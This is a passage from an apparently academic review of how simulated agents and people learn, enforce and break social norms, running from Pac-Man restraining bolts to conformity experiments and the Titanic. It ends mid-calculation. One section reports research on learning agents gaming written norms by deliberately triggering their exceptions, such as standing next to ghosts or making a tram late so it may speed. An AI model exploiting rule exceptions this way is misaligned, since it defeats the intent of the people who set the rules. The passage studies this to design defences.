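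Suppose a newcomer to the village thinks there is a 5% chance of a norm against taking grain from the store, and sees a hungry woman walk past the open door. Walking past is worth 0 to her. Taking a sack is worth 2 if there is no norm and −2 if there is one, because breaking the norm subtracts 4. The simulated agents assume that others choose an action with a probability proportional to e^Q, where Q is the action's value to the person choosing, so the newcomer expects her to walk past 12% of the time without the norm and 88% of the time with it. She is about 7.4 times as likely to walk past if the norm exists, so Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the norm by 7.4. The newcomer's belief rises from 5% to 28%. If two more hungry people walk past, it rises to 74% and then 96%.

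The inference relies on knowing what people want, which lets it account for people who leave the store alone because they have enough to eat. If the woman had just eaten and had no use for the grain, she would walk past half the time even without the norm, so the newcomer's belief would rise only to about 9%.

In the main experiment, three experienced agents and one learner lived in a world of apple trees beside a river. Apples grew back more slowly when the river was dirty or when few other apples were nearby. The experienced agents followed five norms. For example, they did not take apples from each other's territory, and an agent in the role of cleaner had to clean the river once it was more than 30% polluted. The learner considered 68 possible norms, updated its belief in each one separately, and complied with those it thought sufficiently probable. The researchers ran each condition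 13 times.

The learner acquired most of the norms within 300 steps, whereas agents that learn norms from reward alone can need millions. The exception was a farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples, which the learner gave a probability of only 0.4 after 300 steps. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to hand over the apples and often failed, so the learner tended to conclude that no such duty existed.

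The learner also came to believe in norms that nobody was following. By the end, it had accepted 83% of the five real norms, but only 32% of all the norms it accepted were real. When the others followed just one norm, only 6% were real. Some mistakes came from the conditions the learner happened to observe. Because the cleaner kept the river fairly clean, the learner never saw anyone moving about when it was more than 55% polluted, and inferred that this was forbidden. Other mistakes came from updating each belief separately. Evidence for a duty to clean at 30% pollution also seemed to support a duty to clean at 40%, so the learner accepted both.

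To test whether norms outlast the agents that follow them, the researchers gave six agents limited lifespans and replaced each one that died with a newcomer that knew nothing. The norm against eating too many apples survived even when lives lasted only 50 steps, but the duties disappeared even when lives lasted 600. Any agent could demonstrate a prohibition to a newcomer, but only agents in the same role could demonstrate a duty, and each role had just two agents. The agents also chose again every 10 steps which norms to follow among those they were unsure about, so they sometimes abandoned a duty halfway through, which gave the others even less to learn from.

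In a last experiment, three learners started with no experienced agents to watch. They tried out possible norms, took each other's behaviour as evidence, and converged on a shared set without punishing anyone. Many of these norms served no purpose. The researchers attribute this to the agents' built-in dislike of breaking any norm they believe exists. Once an agent believes a useless rule exists, it follows the rule, which helps convince the others.

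The Bayesian model gives its agents a motive to comply, so they only have to learn the rules. In the model with public sanctions, agents have to learn to comply, but they start with a motive to punish as the group does. A model in which agents started with neither motive would have to explain how they acquire one, as MacGlashan and colleagues try to do with evolution.

### Norms for helping the worst off

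Agents that learn norms from what others do or punish will learn unfair norms as readily as fair ones. In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025) tried to avoid this by giving each of their RAWL·E agents a principle of its own. They took it from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that when an unequal distribution does not benefit everyone, those who have least should come first.

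Four agents forage for berries and lose health at every step. In one version, each has its own allotment, and some allotments grow more berries than others. An agent can eat a berry or throw it to another agent, which earns the thrower a reward of 0.5. A RAWL·E agent also gains 0.4 when its action improves the position of the worst-off agent, and loses 0.4 when it could have done so but didn't. The researchers compared these agents with ordinary learners that received no such signal. To keep the comparison fair, they gave RAWL·E agents 0.8 instead of 1 for finding or eating a berry.

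The simulation counts a behaviour as a norm once 90% of the agents have adopted it, which in a group of four means all of them. By the definitions used here, this is a descriptive norm. The RAWL·E agents adopted more sharing norms than the ordinary learners did. One was to throw a berry when the agent was in good health, had a moderate supply, and had a neighbour who was doing badly.

In the allotment version, the researchers measured each agent's well-being by how long its health and stock of berries would keep it alive. Across 2,000 runs, the worst-off agent's well-being averaged 10.8 with RAWL·E and 7.2 without, and inequality was half as great with RAWL·E. The worst off would be expected to do better, since the designers rewarded agents for helping them. The group's total well-being also rose, from 51.5 to 59.8, which is more informative because it means the gains of the worst off did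 not simply come from everyone else. However, the worst-off agents did not eat significantly more berries, so much of their gain may have been in berries they held in reserve.

A norm like this could prevent overrides in the village, since one donated unit of food made honest work the safe choice in the threshold example. The simulation cannot test this because its agents cannot steal.

### Written norms and how learners escape them

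Some researchers give the agent an explicit norm and study how it responds. Several have used Pac-Man, an arcade game in which the player moves through a maze eating pellets. Ghosts wander the maze and normally kill the player, but for a while after eating a special pellet, the player can eat them for 200 points each. A "vegan" norm forbids eating ghosts.

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, enforced such norms with small programs called normative restraining bolts. A bolt tracks what has happened in the game and subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever it detects a violation. Earlier bolts worked only in small worlds, where the learner could store a value for every state in a table. Neufeld and colleagues combined bolts with neural networks, which can estimate values for states the agent has never visited. They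 used the standard algorithms DQN, which estimates Q, and PPO, which adjusts the policy directly.

Without a norm, DQN agents ate 3.7 ghosts per game and scored 1,490 points on average. With the vegan norm, they ate fewer than one ghost in 100 games and scored 869. The researchers tested 100 penalties between 50 and 5,000 and chose 1,637, about eight times what a ghost is worth. A smaller penalty might have been enough, since they were looking for a good balance of compliance and score, not the smallest penalty that would work.

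They also tested a conflict between norms. A second norm required the agent to eat a ghost before its score reached 100, and it took priority over the vegan norm. The best an agent could do was eat exactly one ghost. PPO agents came close, eating 1.03 ghosts per game on average and violating the higher-priority norm in under 4% of games. DQN agents mostly avoided eating ghosts. They violated the higher-priority norm in 41% of games, won only 18%, and scored 44 points on average.

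DQN agents that had to learn from images of the screen could learn either norm alone, but training failed when the two conflicted. The penalty for eating a ghost is immediate, but the penalty for not eating one comes only when the score reaches 100. The agents did not connect this later penalty with their failure to eat a ghost. Köster's foragers faced a similar problem because the poison took effect late. Other agents solved it by punishing them as soon as they ate the poisonous food, but the Pac-Man agent has no neighbours to do this.

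A learner can also escape a written norm by bringing about the condition that cancels it, which is the norm avoidance that Alcaraz describes. If the vegan rule lets the player eat an orange ghost in self-defense when standing next to one, a learner that gets points for eating ghosts has reason to go and stand next to orange ones. Similarly, a tram that is allowed to exceed the speed limit only when it is late can make itself late by waiting at a stop to pick up more passengers, and then speed.

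Alcaraz tested this in six tiny, hand-built situations. The policy that maximised reward behaved as he intended in only one of them. He proposes that the agent learn separate values for violations, cancelled norms and reward. The agent first avoids violations, then avoids taking advantage of cancelled norms if it was responsible for the cancellation, and considers reward last. It counts as responsible if another available action would have made the cancellation less likely. This simple version got four of the six situations right. A version that also preferred fully compliant routes to a goal got five, and a third got all six by allowing the agent to benefit from a cancellation it had caused while legitimately pursuing another goal.

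These scores measure agreement with Alcaraz's view of the right behaviour, and he accepts that readers might disagree about one case. Similar disagreements arise about people's behaviour. He mentions reports that more people adopted dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns, partly because dog owners were allowed out for walks, but someone who had always wanted a dog would have behaved the same way.

Norm avoidance complicates the study of overrides, because norms often include exceptions for need. If the village allowed the starving to take grain, a villager who let his larder run empty to qualify would seem as desperate to an onlooker as one who had been unlucky.

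### Coordination that task reward did not produce

In all these simulations, the designers added a reward or penalty connected with norms, or let one evolve. An agent might not need such a reward or penalty if norm-like behaviour already served its own goals. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a situation where norm-like behaviour should serve an agent's goals, when a pedestrian and a vehicle reach a crossing at the same time.

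Each player begins with 50 points, loses points by changing speed, and gains 50 by crossing first. In a collision, the vehicle's score becomes −100 and the pedestrian's −150. The researchers recorded 3,456 encounters between 96 people. In the successful ones, it became predictable early which player would go ahead and which would give way. The player with the better starting position or speed usually went first, with some bias towards the vehicle, which had less to lose from a collision.

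They wrote these three principles into the instructions for several language models, the programs behind chatbots, and trained simpler, faster programs to imitate one of the models. When people played against these programs in real time, pairs that included the version with the principles earned nearly four times as many total points as pairs that included the version without them, and 43% more than pairs of people. Programs trained to imitate people directly did worse. Among these, programs trained only on the smoothest encounters did worse than those also trained on collisions, apparently because they never learned to recover from a bad start.

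The principles also worked when the researchers turned them into rewards for a reinforcement learner, while agents that learned from the points alone still performed poorly. Self-interest may still be able to produce norms, because the language-model version with the principles earned about two and a half times as many points for itself as the version without them. An agent that maximised its points perfectly should therefore have done at least as well. The reinforcement learners trained on points alone seem to have failed to find the behaviour, rather than being discouraged from it by their reward. The extra rewards may have helped by giving feedback during the encounter instead of only at the end.

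Whether the principles are social norms is also debatable. Yang and colleagues call them that, but the pedestrian may give way only because a collision would be worse, and nobody in the game could disapprove of a player who didn't give way. The principles are closer to a descriptive norm, or to a convention about which side of a pavement to walk on. Such a convention is still useful. When a program met an exact copy of itself, it did much better if it took starting advantages into account, because otherwise the two copies had no way to settle which should yield.

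### Rewards that the designer chose

In most of these simulations, the designer decides how much weight an agent gives to a norm. As Neufeld and colleagues raised the penalty for eating ghosts, their agent ate fewer and fewer, until the number levelled off near zero. With a penalty of 50, the agent would still have gained 150 points for each ghost. The number of violations in such a simulation therefore depends at least as much on the penalty as on learning, and it can't be used to estimate how often people would break a comparable norm.

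Nobody chooses people's rewards in this way, so researchers have to infer them from behaviour. Suppose a villager could steal a sack worth 4 to him from the store but leaves it there. He may expect a sanction of 5, dislike stealing as much as he would dislike a loss of 5, or expect a sanction of 2 and dislike stealing as much as a loss of 3. A simulation based on any of these would reproduce his behaviour, so researchers cannot tell from a good match which is true of him. A simulation can show that a mechanism is sufficient. For example, agents that dislike breaking any rule they believe in can converge on shared norms without sanctions, but researchers need other evidence to establish that people are like this.

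The designer also solves problems that people have to solve for themselves. The berry planters change colour, so everyone can see who has been working. The Bayesian learner starts with a list of 68 possible norms that includes the right ones. The Pac-Man agent receives a signal showing which duties are pending. Someone arriving in a village gets no such help, and may learn much more slowly or learn different norms.

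This matters most for overrides. In Woodgate and colleagues' simulation, an agent loses 1 point when it dies, no more than an ordinary learner gets for eating one berry, and a berry brings the same reward to a starving agent as to a healthy one. An agent that dies also loses future rewards and a bonus for surviving to the end, but nothing makes food more urgent as it weakens. A designer who wanted an agent to obey when fed and steal when starving would have to make food more rewarding as hunger grows or attach a large penalty to death. The numbers the designer picked would then determine how hungry the agent had to be before it began to steal.

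Predictions that hold across a wide range of rewards are more useful, because researchers can test them on people without knowing exactly what those people value. The contrast between flexible theft and stubborn punishment may be one such prediction, and MacGlashan and colleagues tested it on human participants after the simulation.

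## Experiments on how people learn norms and learn to break them

The designer of a simulation chooses what its agents find rewarding, but people in an experiment already have their own preferences. Researchers can still control what participants earn, what they see others do and whether anyone punishes them, and then infer from their choices what they have learned.

### Disagreeing with a group

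If people find agreement rewarding, learning that everyone else disagrees with them should be like missing a reward they expected. In the update rule, r would be lower than Q, so the prediction error would be negative. In *Reinforcement learning signal predicts social conformity*, Klucharev, Hytönen and colleagues (2009) looked for such an error in the brain. Women in a scanner rated the attractiveness of female faces. After each rating, they saw how a group had supposedly rated the same face. About half an hour later, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to rate all the faces again, without showing the group's ratings. The women's new ratings had moved towards the group's.

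*The neuroscience of social conformity*, a review, reports that when a participant in the scanner gave a rating that differed from the group's, activity rose in the rostral cingulate zone, a frontal area that helps to process conflict. Activity fell in the nucleus accumbens, which responds to expected reward. The larger these changes were, the more likely the participant was to change her rating later.

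At least part of the change in ratings has a simpler explanation, regression to the mean. Suppose a woman rates a face 6 out of 6. The group's rating can only be the same or lower. If her 6 was partly a whim, she will probably rate the face lower next time whatever the group thinks, and it will look as if she has conformed. Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology*, had students rate faces twice without ever showing them the group's ratings. The students' ratings still moved towards the group's.

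Schnuerch, Schnuerch and Gibbons (2015), in *Assessing and correcting for regression toward the mean in deviance-induced social conformity*, measured how much conformity remains after removing this effect. They had 54 women rate 180 faces twice, but showed the group's ratings to only half of them. Whether the group's rating was higher or lower accounted for about 66% of the variation in rating changes among the women who saw it and about 50% among those who didn't, a statistically reliable difference. People did conform, but much of the change that earlier experiments had counted as conformity would have happened without seeing the group's ratings.

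The brain signal may not show reward learning, because the same area can be active for different reasons. In *Testing the reinforcement learning hypothesis of social conformity*, Levorsen, Ito and colleagues (2020) scanned 25 people while they did a conformity task and an ordinary reward-learning task. Disagreement with the group and prediction errors about reward activated some of the same areas, but the detailed patterns of activity within those areas were largely distinct. The overlap is therefore weaker evidence of reward learning than it had seemed, though an experiment with only 25 participants could have missed a shared pattern.

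Klucharev and Shestakova (2012) report in *Neurological signatures of social influence* that people conformed less after magnetic stimulation of the medial frontal cortex. This is better evidence than a brain scan can provide that the area contributes to conformity, but it does not show what the area computes.

A signal that drives conformity might be weaker in people who often break norms. In *Neural Mechanisms Involved in Social Conformity and Psychopathic Traits*, Overgaauw, Jansen and colleagues (2019) gave 1,057 women a questionnaire on psychopathic traits and scanned 42 who had scored near the top or bottom. The women who were scanned rated how trustworthy faces looked. High and low scorers conformed to a similar extent, and in both groups the nucleus accumbens was more active when others agreed with them. None of the women had a psychiatric disorder. Rating faces is also very different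 from the lying or stealing associated with psychopathy, and someone might readily adopt other people's opinions but still ignore their disapproval.

### Reward or imitation

People could also conform to a group by copying it, without finding agreement pleasant. Mauter and Liljeholm (2026), in *Reward and Imitation in Social Conformity*, compared these explanations in two studies with 359 people in total. Participants played online in groups of three. On each trial, all three chose between the same two abstract shapes, then saw what each shape had paid and what the others had chosen. The two shapes had the same average payoff, so following the others could not help anyone earn more.

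The researchers compared two learning rules. In the first, agreement is an extra reward:

V ← V + α(money + γ × agreement − V)

Here V is the value of a shape, agreement is the number of other players who made the same choice, and γ is how much the learner enjoys it. In the imitation rule, the learner keeps separate averages for the money a shape has paid and the support it has had from other players, and adds them together:

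V ← V + α(money − average money) + β(agreement − average agreement)

Both rules predict that people will sometimes repeat a losing choice because others made it too. After losing, participants were indeed more likely to stay with a shape if both of the others had chosen it than if neither had.

The social-reward rule, unlike the imitation rule, predicts that people will come to like whatever accompanies agreement, because a reward tends to make whatever comes with it more attractive. Heyes thinks standing up became pleasant for the Victorian child in this way. Mauter and Liljeholm therefore varied the background colour of the results screen with the outcome, using one colour for winning when everyone agreed, for example, and another for losing when everyone agreed. In the first study, participants came to like colours slightly more when they accompanied winning money. Agreement made no detectable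 difference to how much they liked a colour, or to which colour they chose when the researchers offered them two. The imitation rule also predicted their choices better than the social-reward rule.

Money accounted for only about 4% of the variation in the colour ratings, so the study could have missed a weaker reward from agreement. Two strangers who pick the same shape also aren't expressing approval, and a parent's smile may be rewarding even if silent agreement isn't. Still, the result counts against treating every case of conformity as a response to social reward, and it suggests that Heyes's route to internalisation may need expressed approval rather than agreement alone.

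It also offers another reading of the brain scans. The imitation rule also contains a prediction error, but about what other people do. Activity in an area that responds when the group disagrees might therefore reflect an error in predicting the group's behavior rather than a missed reward. Zhang and colleagues similarly distinguish copying the most common action from choosing actions according to the feedback others receive for them, and only the second depends on reward.

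### What one person's behaviour suggests about the rest

A newcomer who sees one villager steal has to decide whether stealing is that person's habit or the village's norm. Hertz's zapping game provides some evidence about how people decide. Players who started among harmful zappers were slow to change, but in the version where a zap gave its target a small bonus, players adapted whichever way the norm changed.

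Hertz compared three learning models. In one, a player learns about each of the others separately. In another, one player's action changes the estimate for everybody equally. The third model, which fitted best, falls between these two and lets the player generalise some kinds of behaviour to the whole group more readily than other kinds. The table shows this model's predictions after one observation, using the average learning rates and starting estimates for each version of the game.

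| What the player sees | Estimated chance that the same player will zap | Estimated chance that each of the others will zap |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful zap | Rises from 45% to 68% | Rises from 45% to 52% |
| Someone holding back from a harmful zap | Falls from 45% to 40% | Stays at 45% |
| A helpful zap | Rises from 49% to 71% | Stays at 49% |
| Someone holding back from a helpful zap | Falls from 49% to 34% | Falls from 49% to 43% |

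Players treated a harmful act, or a failure to help, as a sign of what the whole group was like, but they credited a kind act, or restraint, mostly to the individual. If people do this outside the game, one theft could make a newcomer expect worse of everyone in a village, while an honest villager would improve only his own reputation. A norm against harm would then be hard to learn from other people's behaviour, even if most of them followed it.

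This is learning from errors in predicting what other people will do. The model also contains a weight that makes a player more likely to zap those he expects will zap. It does not explain why. He might fear them, want revenge, imitate them, or, as in Bicchieri's account, prefer to hold back only if others do. Simple revenge seems an incomplete explanation, because a model based on reciprocity fitted the data less well. But all three programs in a group followed the same norm, which made it hard to separate what players learned from being zapped from what they learned by watching others.

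### Learning how to punish

Norms also govern how people respond to violations. In one village, people may confront a thief, while in another they only talk about him behind his back. Désilets, Brisson and colleagues (2026) call such rules metanorms. In *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, they tested whether people learn these rules by watching others.

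The final sample was 314 adults in Quebec, 293 of them women. The researchers took 39 short scenes from an earlier experiment, each describing someone breaking a norm, such as a parent swearing at a daycare centre. Participants rated how inappropriate the behaviour was in 17 of the scenes, and chose what they would do if they saw it. They could do nothing, criticise the person to someone else, avoid the person in future, or make a derogatory remark to the person's face. For each of the other 22 scenes, they guessed how a previous participant had responded and then saw the answer. The answers were real, but the researchers had picked them so that 15 of the 22 showed the same punishment. Some participants saw mostly gossip, others mostly avoidance, and the rest mostly confrontation. Finally, everyone responded to the first 17 scenes again.

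Before seeing anyone else's answers, participants chose to do nothing 73% of the time. They chose gossip 12% of the time, confrontation 10% and avoidance 5%. The villager's neighbours may therefore be less inclined to punish him than their disapproval suggests. In the earlier condition for theft, p depends on more than whether somebody sees him.

Watching others changed these choices a little. Among participants who had seen mostly gossip, the estimated chance of choosing it rose from 2.6% to 6.0%, while in the other two groups it rose by about 1 percentage point. (These estimates are lower than the raw percentages because they come from a statistical model that accounts for how inappropriate each scene seemed.) Avoidance rose from 1.2% to 2.7% among those who had seen mostly avoidance, and confrontation from 1.0% to 1.6% among those who had seen mostly confrontation. Each of these increases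 was reliably larger than the increase in only one of the other two groups.

The researchers tested participants on different scenes from those in which they had watched other people. Participants could not have copied a response to a particular violation, so they must have learned something more general, such as "people here gossip". A learner that stores a separate value for each action in each state would not generalize this way unless it treated all the scenes as similar. Participants learned by comparing their guesses with other people's answers, as in Hertz's game, and received no reward or punishment for their choices.

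There is little sign that participants internalised anything. They became more willing to punish the behaviour, but their ratings of how inappropriate it was did not change overall. Ratings did rise by about 0.2 on a seven-point scale for scenes where a participant switched from doing nothing to punishing. Choosing to punish an act may make people think worse of it, or the change in opinion may come first.

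Because all three groups saw mostly punishment, we can't tell whether seeing other people mostly do nothing would have made participants more tolerant. Some of the general rise in punishment may also have come from answering the same questions twice. Finally, participants risked nothing by saying they would rebuke a stranger, whereas in a real confrontation the stranger might answer back.

People can also learn to enforce a bad norm. Abbink and colleagues found that people punished others for not contributing to a group project even when contributions left the group worse off, and this punishment kept the wasteful contributions going. In Köster and colleagues' simulation, foragers also enforced a pointless rule, a taboo on harmless berries, but it helped them learn a useful one.

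### Frequent fines and severe fines

The theory of rare punishment predicts that people who learn from small samples of experience will break a rule more often when sanctions are rare and severe than when they are frequent and mild. Teodorescu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Frequency of enforcement is more important than the severity of punishment in reducing violation behaviors*. Participants were repeatedly tempted to break a rule for money, under a policy of either frequent inspections with small fines or rare inspections with large fines. The average fine per violation was the same under both policies.

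Participants broke the rule less often when inspections were frequent. This effect was larger for people who had broken the rule more often before enforcement began, and it persisted when the researchers announced the size of the fine in advance. It disappeared when the policy with less frequent inspections still carried a moderate chance of inspection.

A planner who knew the odds and cared only about average earnings would have responded the same way to both policies. Someone who strongly disliked risk would have feared the large, rare fine more. The results fit a learner who relies on a few recent experiences, since a rare fine is usually missing from them. Some participants may have kept the rule because they had internalised it, but that cannot explain the difference between the policies, because a dislike of cheating would not depend on how the experimenter divided up the same average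 fine.

However, a fine is a simple sanction. It has a known size, arrives at once, and comes from an experimenter the participant will never see again. A neighbour's contempt may last for years, and suffering it once may be enough to keep a person from breaking the norm again.

### Carrying habits into new games

Earlier experience with other people may also affect how someone treats strangers. In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand (2016) gave participants a history of cooperation or selfishness by having them play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, which usually lasted a long time for some participants and ended quickly for others. The researchers then observed how participants behaved in unrelated games.

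The length of a game changes which behaviour earns more reward. In the game between two households, each gets 3 if both leave the store alone and 1 if both take from it, and a household that takes while the other refrains gets 4. Suppose each household leaves the store alone until the other takes from it, and then takes from it in every later round. If there is a 50% chance of another round after each one, a household that refrains can expect 6 in total, compared with 5 if it starts taking. If the chance is one in eight, the totals are about 3.4 for refraining and 4.1 for taking. So people can learn from reward alone to cooperate in long games and to be selfish in short ones.

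Afterwards, everyone played one-shot games with new partners, where being generous earned them nothing. Participants who had played the long games were more generous, more trusting and more willing to punish selfishness. Because the experimenters had created the earlier experience themselves, this supports the suggestion that people bring habits from ordinary life into anonymous games.

The participants may have learned to expect cooperation rather than acquired a habit in the strict sense, since someone who has just met a series of cooperative partners has reason to expect the next one to cooperate. That would explain why she trusts a stranger with money, but it explains less well why she gives money to someone who can only receive it. A version of the rat experiment could help test this by giving participants convincing evidence that their new partners were selfish. Someone who planned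 should become less generous immediately, while someone who acted from habit should take several rounds to change.

### What breaking a norm does to the person who breaks it

In *Habits of Virtue*, participants learned from a long series of games. *The emergence of deviance* reports two randomised experiments, with 3,499 participants in total, on whether a single violation can change what a person does next. Participants played games in which cooperation was the norm and players could not punish each other. The researchers offered some of them money to break the norm in one round. Later, all the participants played different games with different groups, without this incentive.

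People who had broken the norm became more likely to break other norms in the new games. Survey answers suggested that this was because, after a violation, they expected further violations to have milder consequences for them. Their view of what kind of person they were did not change.

A reward learner should behave this way. A person who has always cooperated can only guess what will happen if she stops, and her guess may be too pessimistic, as with the hot stove. She tried it because she was paid to, and nothing bad happened. If her view of herself had changed, that would have suggested a different process, in which she concluded from her own conduct that she was someone who breaks rules.

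The researchers assigned the offer of money at random, but participants then decided whether to accept it. The offer may also have affected later behaviour directly. People offered money to break one norm might conclude that the experimenter doesn't mind if they break others, or that the point of the exercise is to earn money. If so, part of the effect came from the offer and would not occur after an ordinary violation.

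The result suggests that an override can turn into a learned violation. In the model of hunger, a stolen meal is worth 4g − 4 to a villager whose food level is g units below the set point. He expects a sanction of 10 for theft, so he steals only when g is more than 3.5. If he steals four times during a famine without being punished, and his learning rate is 0.25, the sanction he expects falls to 7.5, then 5.6, 4.2 and 3.2. He will then steal even when g is 2, when he is nearly full and a meal is worth only 4, so the stealing that hunger started continues after the famine because he has learned to expect a smaller sanction.

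Suppose that 6 of the 10 is his own dislike of stealing and 4 is the sanction he expects. Finding that nobody punishes him could lower the 4 to 0, but the 6 should remain, so he would still steal only at a gap above 2.5. The experiments measured what participants expected and how they saw themselves, so they do not show whether people also come to dislike breaking a norm less after they have broken it.

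People can also learn that breaking a norm has few consequences by watching others. Bicchieri, Dimant and colleagues (2022) describe earlier experiments in which people became much less willing to comply after seeing their peers break a norm. These participants apparently took the violation as evidence of what people do, whereas the falling handbill in the clean garage seems to have drawn the driver's attention to everyone else's good behaviour.

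### Why people obey a pointless rule

*Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) tested whether people follow a rule when breaking it would earn them more money. In its traffic light task, a participant moves a figure across a computer screen. The instructions are to wait at a red light until it turns green, but the participant earns less the longer she takes. Crossing on red harms nobody, and in the basic version the participant is alone and anonymous and faces no penalty. Most people waited, although a reward learner should cross on red under these conditions.

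Gächter and colleagues attribute compliance to four things: an intrinsic respect for rules, outside incentives such as fines, social expectations, and concern for other people. The basic version of their experiment removes the incentives and the harm to others, leaving respect for rules and social expectations as reasons to comply. People who expected others to wait and to consider waiting appropriate were more likely to wait themselves.

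This link could run either way, because people who have decided to wait may assume that most others would too. So the researchers also showed participants how their peers behaved. Seeing others cross on red made participants less likely to wait and changed how socially appropriate they thought crossing was. Their compliance therefore depended partly on what they believed about other people, as Bicchieri's account requires, even though those people could do nothing to them.

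Nothing in the task rewarded waiting, so reward learning can explain the waiting only through what participants had learned earlier. A red light is a poor choice for ruling this out, because most adults have waited at thousands of them and have heard since childhood that crossing on red is dangerous. Participants may have applied the value they had already learned for waiting to a picture on a screen. They may also have wanted to do what the researchers had asked. A completely unfamiliar rule would make habit a less likely explanation, although people can also have a general habit of following instructions.

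As with contributions in public goods games, waiting should fade with enough unrewarded practice if it is a habit, but persist if it comes from an internalised respect for rules. A computer task lasting only a few rounds is too short to show which happens.

The people who crossed on red understood the rule and broke it for money, but they did not necessarily all override it. Some may have accepted the rule and decided that the money mattered more. Others may never have given the rule any weight because it was obviously pointless. Offering the same person different amounts to cross would help distinguish the two groups. Someone who waits when offered a penny but crosses for a pound gives the rule some weight, whereas someone who crosses for a penny may not have accepted it at all.

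### Learning when to trust a moral rule

Maximilian Maier, Vanessa Cheung and Falk Lieder studied whether seeing the outcome of one moral decision changes how people make the next. Participants read a series of realistic dilemmas in which a moral rule favoured one choice and weighing harms against benefits favoured the other, such as whether to harm someone to prevent greater harm to others. After each decision, they learned what happened as a result. Following the rule tended to turn out well for some participants, while weighing harms against benefits tended to turn out well for others.

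Participants moved towards whichever approach had led to better outcomes. Because each dilemma was different, they could not repeat an action that had worked. Maier and colleagues concluded from computational models that many participants had learned about the approach itself, which the researchers call metacognitive learning. The change carried over to decisions about donations and to participants' stated moral views.

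The update rule can describe this if Q is the value of a way of deciding rather than of an action. Suppose a woman assigns a value of 5 to following rules and 4 to weighing the consequences. She breaks a rule after weighing the consequences, and the outcome is worth 10 to her. With a learning rate of 0.25, the value of weighing the consequences rises to 4 + 0.25 × (10 − 4) = 5.5. This is above the 5 for following rules, so she will weigh the consequences in the next dilemma, even if it concerns a different rule. In the village, a father who stole to save his children and was glad he did might become more willing to lie or break a promise when he thinks it will do good.

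This example makes it hard to treat reward learning and internalised values as rival explanations. The outcomes in the dilemmas happened to other people, and the participants gained nothing from them. An agent that cared only about its own gain would have had nothing to learn from. The participants must already have cared whether the story ended well, and that concern served as the reward they learned from.

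They may also have learned more than the outcomes justified. A reasonable decision can turn out badly, and people make few grave moral decisions in ordinary life. If the father's theft happens to go well, he draws a conclusion from one case that would take many cases to support. If it goes terribly, the hot-stove effect may keep him from ever breaking a rule again.

### What small stakes and short sessions leave out

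Most of these participants had little to lose. Hertz paid a fixed $3.50 for 15 minutes. Mauter and Liljeholm paid $10 and a bonus of up to $10 more. Désilets and colleagues entered participants in a draw for gift cards. Obeying a rule didn't leave anyone hungry, so none of these experiments can show how much need it would take for people to break one.

Results from experiments with small stakes can't safely be extrapolated in a straight line to larger ones. Larger gains make a violation more tempting, but sanctions usually grow with them and make it more frightening. Behaviour may also change near the desperation threshold, and the difference between losing one dollar and losing two tells us little about the difference between having nearly enough food and having too little. Someone who waits at a red light on a screen for the sake of the rule might give up only a few pennies to follow it,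 or might follow it almost no matter how much she stood to lose, and her behaviour in the experiment would be the same in either case.

Another problem is that these experiments measured only short-term changes. In the experiments on faces, participants gave their new ratings 20 or 30 minutes after seeing the group's, and Désilets and colleagues tested their participants in the same session. A change that lasts half an hour could be an internalised norm, an early stage of a habit, or a guess that the participant will drop when she next talks to her friends. To tell these apart, researchers would have to test people again weeks later, preferably somewhere unlike the laboratory and with no reminder of the group.

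Short sessions also leave out delayed sanctions, which are some of the most important in ordinary life. The participants in *The emergence of deviance* learned that they could break a norm without being penalized. They were right about those games, because no other player could punish them and the groups soon changed. A villager who steals one evening and hears nothing about it the next morning might draw the same conclusion, but he could later find that nobody will help him with his roof.

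## Evidence from hunger, poverty and shipwreck

Researchers cannot starve or endanger people to test whether they keep their norms when survival is at stake, so they use records of real emergencies or work with people who are already poor. The stakes in these cases are high enough, but other conditions change along with the danger, and researchers usually arrive after people have made their choices.

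Shipwrecks seem to offer an unusually clear case. When a ship is sinking and the lifeboats cannot hold everyone, one norm requires men to let women and children go first. A man who obeys it may die, and passenger lists record who survived.

### The Titanic and the Lusitania

The Titanic hit an iceberg in April 1912 and took 2 hours and 40 minutes to sink. In May 1915, a German submarine torpedoed the Lusitania, which sank in 18 minutes. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Titanic vs. Lusitania*, 31.3% of the 2,207 people on the Titanic survived, as did 38.5% of the 1,949 on the Lusitania. Frey, Savage and Torgler (2010), in *Interaction of natural survival instincts and internalized social norms*, compared the two similar ships to study the effect of time. According to *Time* magazine, they collected each passenger's age, gender, ticket class and number of relatives on board.

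Survival patterns on the Titanic and the Lusitania were very different. In HeraldNet's *Women and children first?*, Torgler says that women on the Titanic had a 53% higher probability of surviving than men, and that he and his colleagues found no such effect on the Lusitania. He must mean percentage points, because women on the Titanic survived at more than three times the rate of men. Wise adds in *Sinking Ships* that men aged 16 to 35 were the least likely to survive the Titanic, whereas most survivors of the Lusitania were young men and women fit enough to fight their way to the boats.

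Frey and colleagues attribute the difference to time pressure. On the Lusitania, they argue, people acted on their first impulse, to flee, while the Titanic sank slowly enough for people to start following social norms again. The habit account predicts the reverse, that people keep norms best when they have no time to think. The experiments with time pressure gave little support to that prediction, though participants were risking a few coins rather than their lives.

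Comparing the Titanic and the Lusitania can show that men do not always behave the same way in a shipwreck, but not why. Everyone on the Lusitania faced the same combination of circumstances, so even with many passengers, the comparison can't separate the effect of the quick sinking from the effects of wartime or of having read about the Titanic three years earlier. Smithsonian Magazine notes that the Lusitania leaned so far that the crew could not launch all its lifeboats, and a man who wanted to give up his seat may never have reached one. An earlier paper on the Titanic by the same researchers doesn't add independent support. Frey and colleagues acknowledged in a published correction that it contained much of the same data and that they should have cited it.

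Both captains ordered that women and children go first, so the order alone cannot explain the difference. But the Titanic's officers had more time to enforce it, and some reportedly shot at men who disobeyed. The extra time may therefore have influenced the men through sanctions as well as through any norms they had internalised.

A small calculation shows how much enforcement could matter. Suppose a man has a 90% chance of living if he takes a seat and a 20% chance if he gives it up. He values his life at 100, and if he survives by taking a seat, he will live in disgrace, which costs him s. He takes the seat if

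0.9 × (100 − s) > 0.2 × 100

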